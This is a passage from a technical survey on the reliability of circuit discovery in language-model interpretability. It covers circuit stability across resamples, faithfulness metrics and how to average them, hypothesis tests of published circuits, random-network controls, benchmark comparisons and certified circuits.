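More data does not remove non-identifiability. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) argued in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that several incompatible explanations can meet the usual criteria for a good circuit equally well. The redundant components are a small example. If the criterion is that a two-component circuit should come as close as possible to the full model's score, a with c and b with c tie at 4 points each, and even complete knowledge of the model gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

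The 2026 paper by Méloux and colleagues links the two problems by treating high variance as a symptom of non-identifiability, but each can occur without the other. The edges with means of 1.00 and 0.95 have a definite order, so the top-k circuit is identifiable, but samples of 100 pairs will often produce the wrong circuit. Conversely, a search that always tests a before b returns b with c on every sample, so its circuits have an overlap of 1.00 even though an equally good alternative exists.

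In GPT-2 small, the Jaccard indices formed several clusters. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the procedure may be converging on several distinct, stable circuits. There are at least two simpler explanations. With about 20 edges, the index can take only certain values, such as 0.90, 0.82 and 0.74 for one, two and three substitutions, so some clustering is inevitable. Pruning can also create separate groups, because adding or removing one edge near the threshold can add or remove a whole branch.

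A researcher can distinguish these cases by repeating the analysis with increasing amounts of data. If the overlap rises steadily towards 1, the problem was sampling error. If two groups of circuits persist and both reproduce the model equally well, they are probably real alternatives. For a joint search, the researcher can also keep the data fixed and change the order in which the search tests edges. Any variation in the resulting circuits then cannot come from sampling.

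### Is an overlap of 0.8 enough?

Méloux and colleagues propose a Jaccard index of 0.8 as the threshold for a stable circuit. Two circuits of equal size must share 89% of their edges to reach it. In their own experiments, only one of the eight combinations of model and task reaches the threshold under bootstrap resampling, and its circuit has a single edge. Four of eight reach it with fresh datasets, and three of five with paraphrased prompts.

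A fixed number has the advantage that researchers can commit to it in advance, and 0.8 is a reasonable warning level for circuits with dozens or hundreds of edges. It is too strict for very small ones. A circuit of nine edges can tolerate one substitution, because 8/10 is exactly 0.8, but with fewer than nine edges a single substitution fails. For very large circuits the bar is too lenient. Two random circuits that each contain a fraction f of the model's edges have an expected overlap of about

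f/(2 − f)

Two circuits that each contain a random 5% of the model's edges have an intersection over union of about 0.03 on average. This rises to about 0.33 when each contains half of the edges, and to about 0.8 when each contains 89%.

The bar also ignores how much the unstable edges matter. A circuit could fail because edges with nearly equal scores keep swapping ranks, or pass despite losing the one edge that the rest depend on. Reporting the circuit's size, the overlap expected by chance and the number of input pairs alongside the index would address most of these problems. Listing the scores of the edges that change would show whether the disagreement involves nearly tied edges or high-scoring ones.

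### Reporting more than one circuit

Méloux and colleagues suggest describing a distribution over possible circuits as an alternative to a single answer, with a set of bootstrap circuits as a first approximation. The simplest summary is how often each edge appears. For the edges with means of 1.00 and 0.95, with 100 uncorrelated pairs and one remaining place, the stronger edge would appear in about 69% of bootstrap circuits and the weaker in about 31%, on average over repeated samples. This split is closer to even than the 76% chance of choosing the stronger edge from a single sample, because resampling adds its own noise to that of the original sample. Unlike a single circuit diagram, the frequencies show that the choice was uncertain.

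Frequencies for individual edges can mislead when edges depend on one another. Suppose a joint search tests components in random order and returns the circuit {a, c} in half its runs and {b, c} in the other half. Keeping only the components that appear in more than half the runs leaves c alone, which scores 1 point, although both circuits the search found score 4. It is safer to group similar circuits and report a complete example from each group, with its frequency and performance.

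The bootstrap covers only part of the uncertainty, because every resampled circuit uses the same prompts, counterfactuals, metric and selection rule. A top-k rule applied to noising scores will keep dropping both a and b however many times the researcher resamples. Circuits that include a or b appear only if the researcher also changes the method, for example by running a joint search from several starting points. These circuits belong in a separate group from the bootstrap circuits, because how often they appear depends on the methods the researcher chose to try, not on the data.

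## Testing a circuit on new inputs

Circuits with different edges can behave alike, so researchers judge a circuit by running it in place of the full model and comparing the outputs. The usual measure is *faithfulness*, the circuit's change in the metric divided by the full model's change. A high score means little unless researchers know what a random circuit would score and whether the result holds on prompts not used to find the circuit.

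### What faithfulness measures

To run a circuit alone, the researcher gives the model the clean prompt but holds every edge outside the circuit at its activation from the counterfactual prompt. Edges inside the circuit recompute as usual. Let Y(x) and Y(x′) be the full model's metric on the clean and counterfactual prompts, and Y_C(x) the metric when only the circuit responds to the clean prompt. Then

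Φ = (Y_C(x) − Y(x′)) / (Y(x) − Y(x′))

An empty circuit passes on no clean information, so it gives the counterfactual output and scores 0, while the full model scores 1. If the full model's logit difference is 3.5 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual, a circuit that reaches 2.8 scores 0.8. Scores can exceed 1. For example, an IOI circuit without the negative name movers may favour the correct name more strongly than the full model.

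The shortfall, 1 − Φ, is the joint effect of patching everything outside the circuit, as a share of the full change. For the published IOI circuit, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured a drop of 1.44 from patching the heads outside the circuit and 3.68 from patching all heads. If only heads count as components, the circuit's faithfulness is 1 − 1.44/3.68 = 0.61.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) drew attention to how fragile faithfulness scores are. The paper covered the effect of the replacement activation, distinguished two ways of averaging faithfulness, and found that a circuit's scores on single prompts could vary widely even when the circuit was faithful on average.

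### Two ways to average

Suppose a researcher tests a circuit on two pairs of inputs:

| Pair | Full model's change | Circuit's change | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.8 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |

The mean of the ratios is (0.95 + 5)/2 = 2.98, which suggests a very poor circuit, while the ratio of the means is (3.8 + 0.5)/(4 + 0.1) = 1.05, which suggests a very good one. The ratio of the means is a weighted average of the two scores. It weights each pair in proportion to the full model's change, so the second pair gets only 2% of the weight.

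Wu and colleagues recommend the ratio of the means, partly because it matches how researchers find circuits. Averaging edge scores over prompts is equivalent to scoring the edges on the summed metric, so the circuit should account for the summed behaviour. They also argue for tolerating more error from a circuit on prompts where the model's own behaviour barely changes.

The drawback is that errors can cancel. If the full model's change is 4 on both pairs and the circuit's changes are 2 and 6, the ratio of the means is a perfect 1, although the circuit is wrong by half on each pair. Adding up the absolute gaps avoids both problems:

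Σ|Y_C(x) − Y(x)| / Σ|Y(x) − Y(x′)|

This gives 0.15 for the pairs in the table and 0.50 for the pairs whose errors cancel, where 0 would be perfect. It requires no extra model runs, and a researcher can bootstrap it by resampling pairs and recomputing both sums.

### Prompts with extreme scores

To study the spread, Wu and colleagues use *unfaithfulness*, U = |1 − Φ|. In their main example, they found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small, with a target of 826 edges, for each agreement prompt of the form "The [plural noun] from the [plural noun]". Most prompts had low unfaithfulness, but one reached about 20. They tested each circuit on the same prompt they used to find it, so averaging over unlike prompts can't explain the spread.

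A score of 20 means that the circuit's change was 21 times the full model's, or 19 times as large in the opposite direction. The metric is a difference between two probabilities, so the circuit and the model can differ by at most 2. The full model's change on that prompt was therefore at most 0.1. Adding edges did not reliably reduce unfaithfulness, which on the same prompt was 0.267 with 31 edges and about 80 with some larger circuits.

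Wu and colleagues smooth out these swings by taking the worst score among the circuit and all larger circuits, which they call pessimistic unfaithfulness. This score was highest on prompts where the full model's change was close to zero. The undivided gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. They conclude that the extreme scores come from dividing by such small changes and that the variation is "largely benign".

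Wu and colleagues argue that a circuit of fixed size covers less of the behaviour on prompts where the full model's change is small because the scores of the strongest edges shrink more than those of the weak ones. Suppose the edges in the circuit have scores totalling 0.90 on one prompt and the excluded edges 0.10. On a prompt with a weaker response, the totals might be 0.10 and 0.08. The excluded share has risen from 10% to 44%, even though the excluded total has fallen. They call this uneven shrinking selective contribution scaling, and found it across most templates of the three standard tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. Greater-Than is a partial exception because the gap between strong and weak edges first grows with the full model's change and then falls, so they left the prompts with the largest changes out of that comparison.

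The argument is convincing for the most extreme scores, but part of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Dividing any gap by the full model's change produces high scores where that change is small, whether the circuit is good or bad. The correlation for the undivided gap is more informative, but less favorable to the circuits, because the absolute gap tends to be larger on prompts where the model responds more strongly.

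A small change can also be the sum of large opposing ones. If one group of edges contributes +0.60 and another −0.55, the full model's change is only 0.05. A circuit with just the first group has an unfaithfulness of 11, and its gap of 0.55 is a real error caused by leaving out the second group. A rank correlation over many prompts can't rule out such cases, but listing the gaps for the worst prompts would reveal them.

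The argument also does not extend to new wordings, because Wu and colleagues tested each circuit here on the prompt or template it came from. Their circuit swap, which did test new wordings, produced a real failure.

### Statistical tests of published circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) replaced the single score with tests of three ideals. A circuit should perform as well as the model, the rest of the model should be unable to do the task, and the circuit should contain no unnecessary edges. Each test has a null hypothesis, a claim that the researcher rejects only if the data would be improbable under it (the paper uses a 5% threshold).

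| Test | Null hypothesis | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on 40–60% of prompts | Number of prompts on which each outscores the other |
| Independence | The model's score without the circuit is unrelated to its normal score | A general measure of dependence, compared with its value after shuffling |
| Minimality | Removing a given edge matters more than removing an irrelevant one, in over 90% of comparisons | Number of comparisons in which it matters more |

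The minimality test required edges that could be assumed irrelevant, so they added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges, and recorded the change in score. They repeated this 1,000 to 10,000 times. They also tightened the 5% limit because they were testing many edges.

They applied the tests to six circuits, two of them from Tracr models. The caption of their results table has pass and fail the wrong way round, but their text makes the outcomes clear:

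| Circuit | Model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Tracr transformers | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring completion | Small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A pass is weaker evidence than a fail. In all three tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit meets the ideal, so a circuit passes whenever there is too little data to reject that hypothesis. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference. The equivalence test also doesn't account for the size of the differences between the circuit and the model. A circuit that scores 0.001 below the model on every prompt fails, while one that is 5 logits too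 high on half the prompts and 5 too low on the rest passes.

The minimality failures were substantial, as Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges of the Greater-Than circuit and a fifth of those in the IOI circuit with little loss of faithfulness. Passing the minimality test is again less conclusive than failing it, because the test removes only one edge at a time. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example with three components that output a, b and b. The network combines them by exclusive-or, which gives 1 if an odd number of inputs are 1. The two copies of b cancel, so the output is a. Removing any one component changes the output, but removing both copies of b does not.

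### Random circuits and random networks

Strict tests show that a circuit is imperfect, but not whether it is better than an arbitrary set of edges. To test this, Shi and colleagues built 100 random circuits, tracing random paths from the embeddings to the logits until each circuit had enough edges. Their null hypothesis was that the published circuit beats fewer than 90% of such random circuits on faithfulness. Rejecting it at the 5% level requires the published circuit to beat at least 96 of the 100.

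The IOI and Greater-Than circuits beat random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, while the induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits containing 30%. Even a large random circuit usually lacks something essential, so the first result is less remarkable than it sounds. If each edge had an independent 90% chance of inclusion, a random circuit would contain all of a particular set of 50 edges only 0.5% of the time.

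For every task except docstrings, removing the published circuit did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. But for IOI and Greater-Than, removing the published circuit also did more damage than patching the entire model. Shi and colleagues saw this when they replaced activations with counterfactual ones, but not when they replaced them with zeros. They concluded that damage on removal is not enough to judge a circuit. For IOI, the likely reason is that the remaining heads favour the wrong name without the circuit, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues found.

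Another check is to run the same analysis on a network with random weights. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to respond, because they had deliberately not corrected for the number of regions tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar results for neural networks. In a language model with random weights, activations on 300 sentences from film reviews correlated with whether the review was positive. Correcting for the number of comparisons removes that kind of error. Effects that are well above chance but no larger than in a random network are harder to catch.

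Circuit discovery can have the same problem. Some edges affect a random network's output more than others, so a search can find a small circuit that closely reproduces the output even though the network has learned no mechanism. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, exhaustive searches of toy models have found many incompatible explanations even for random networks. If the trained model's circuit is no smaller or more faithful than circuits from random networks, its size and faithfulness are not evidence of a learned mechanism.

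The ordinary faithfulness ratio works poorly for this comparison because a random network's change in the metric is usually close to zero. Dividing the sum of the absolute gaps by the sum of the absolute changes is more stable, though the researcher should still report the size of the changes.

The check can take fairly little compute. If the trained model beats all B random networks, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 networks are enough to get below 0.05. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomising a single block, rotating the residual stream at one layer, or using a partly trained model. Each of these controls tests a narrower claim. For instance, randomising one block tests whether the result depends on what that block learned.

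### Scoring methods across circuit sizes

Faithfulness usually improves as circuits grow, so a comparison of methods at one size can favour whichever suits that size. Mueller and colleagues deal with this in *MIB* by running each method at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit with a share k of the edges, they compute two areas:

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, for k from 0 to 1

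The circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards circuits that do the task well, including those that outperform the full model. The circuit-model distance (CMD) penalises any departure from the full model, so 0 is best. A method that leaves out the negative name movers could therefore score better on CPR but worse on CMD.

The next table gives CMD scores from April 2025, all computed using matched counterfactuals outside the circuit. ARC-Challenge is a set of difficult school science questions. The last column gives the AUROC for the model trained to contain a known IOI circuit.

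| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | IOI, Llama-3.1 8B | ARC-Challenge, Llama-3.1 8B | Known circuit (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
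| Attribution patching of nodes | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Learned edge mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | not run | not run | 0.74 |

Mueller and colleagues judge EAP-IG with blended inputs to be the best method overall. Node-level circuits do poorly, partly because including a node counts as including all its outgoing edges.

Exact patching did worst at finding the known circuit, even though it measures each edge's effect without approximation. Mueller and colleagues point out that they had to use fewer examples for it, and that effects measured one at a time may not predict the effect of changing many edges together. The smaller sample alone probably doesn't explain the score of 0.28, because random noise would pull the score towards 0.5 rather than below it.

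CMD scores depend little on how well small circuits perform. Because CMD is an area, sizes between 50% and 100% of the edges make up half of its range, while sizes below 2% make up only a fiftieth. A method whose circuits recovered nothing up to 2% of the edges and everything from 5% upwards would still have a CMD of about 0.03. In GPT-2 small, 2% is 650 edges, which is a lot for a person to interpret. A method that recovered nothing until it included the whole model would score 0.75, about the same as the random baseline.

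### Unseen prompts and unseen templates

Testing a circuit on the prompts used to find it can inflate its score, because the circuit may fit peculiarities of those prompts. Choosing the circuit size or threshold that gives the best test score can also inflate the result. To avoid this, *MIB* provides separate sets of examples for finding circuits, tuning and testing. It has two test sets, one public and one private. The IOI prompts in the private set use names and objects that appear in neither the public training data nor the public test data.

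Changing only the names is a mild test of a circuit, because circuits differ much more between sentence templates than between words in the same template. A harder test is to find the circuit on all templates but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each template. Reporting each template's score separately shows where the circuit fails, whereas an average could hide a complete failure on one template.

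Success on a few templates still leaves room for failures elsewhere. If one fixed circuit works on K new templates drawn at random, the 95% upper limit on the share of templates where it fails is

1 − 0.05^(1/K)

The limit is 63% for three templates, 26% for ten and 18% for fifteen. A researcher's templates are not a random sample and are probably more alike than the sentences people use, so the true limit may be higher.

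### Guarantees instead of samples

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, prove that a circuit won't change if someone edits a few of the examples used to find it. They run an existing discovery method on many random subsets, deleting each example with probability p. A component enters the circuit if more than a share τ of the runs include it, and stays out if more than τ exclude it. Otherwise the method abstains. The guarantee covers up to r insertions, deletions or substitutions, where r is the whole-number part of

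log(1.5 − τ) / log p

A subset contains none of the r edited examples with probability p^r, in which case the edits don't affect that run. The edits can therefore change the share of runs that include a component by at most 1 − p^r. If the share was above τ, it stays above one half as long as p^r is at least 1.5 − τ. A majority of runs then still include the component, but the share could drop below τ and turn an inclusion into an abstention.

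With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, r is 5. If the dataset has 1,000 prompts, each run uses about 100 of them, and the guarantee covers changes to five. It doesn't cover a fresh sample, which would replace all 1,000. In Anani and colleagues' tests on IOI and Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, certified circuits used up to 80% fewer edges than ordinary ones, with the same or better accuracy. In image models, they were up to 56% more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of images. These figures are best cases, but they suggest that dropping unstable components can make a circuit more accurate as well as smaller.

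Hadad and colleagues give guarantees about a circuit's behaviour rather than about which components it contains. A circuit can perform very well on average over a sample and still fail on inputs between those tested. They require the circuit's output to stay within a tolerance δ of the model's for every input within a distance ε of a chosen image. To check this, they join the model and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input and bound the difference between their outputs with a verifier, a program that computes bounds on a network's output over a whole region of inputs. Their search removes a component only if the verifier can still certify the remaining circuit.

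They compared this with a search that checks only sampled images, using each method to find 100 circuits on each dataset. They measured circuit size in neurons for MNIST and in convolutional filters for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Sampled circuits that held across the region | Average size, sampled and certified | Average time, sampled and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 0.23 seconds and 50 minutes |
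| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 0.31 seconds and 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 0.11 seconds and 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (runways) | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 0.01 seconds and 3 minutes |

All the certified circuits held, as the search method guarantees. It is more informative that sampled circuits often failed close to the images that produced them, and that a few extra components prevented this. A similar method tests changes to the activations patched in outside the circuit. Only 33–63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation stayed accurate when those activations could vary over a region.

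So far these guarantees exist for small image networks, because verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models. They also cover only the neighbourhoods of the chosen images, so estimating performance on new images still requires testing a sample of them. In a language model, most points near a word's embedding correspond to no word, and a paraphrase can lie far away, so such a guarantee would cover few new wordings even if a verifier could compute it.

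### What to report

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that papers state what they are trying to explain, how uncertain the result is, and which alternatives they have ruled out. For a circuit built from average patching effects, a reader needs:

- the templates and their proportions, the number of independent pairs, and any filter on the model's answers;
- the metric, the counterfactual prompts, and the activations used outside the circuit;
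- the scoring method, with exact patching results for some components, and the selection rule;
- the circuit's size, and how much its edges change when the data or method changes;
- faithfulness as a ratio of means with an interval, the average full-model change, and the largest gaps on single pairs;
- separate results for unseen prompts and for each unseen template;
- the same scores for random circuits of equal size and for circuits found in randomised networks;
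- any other circuits that performed equally well.
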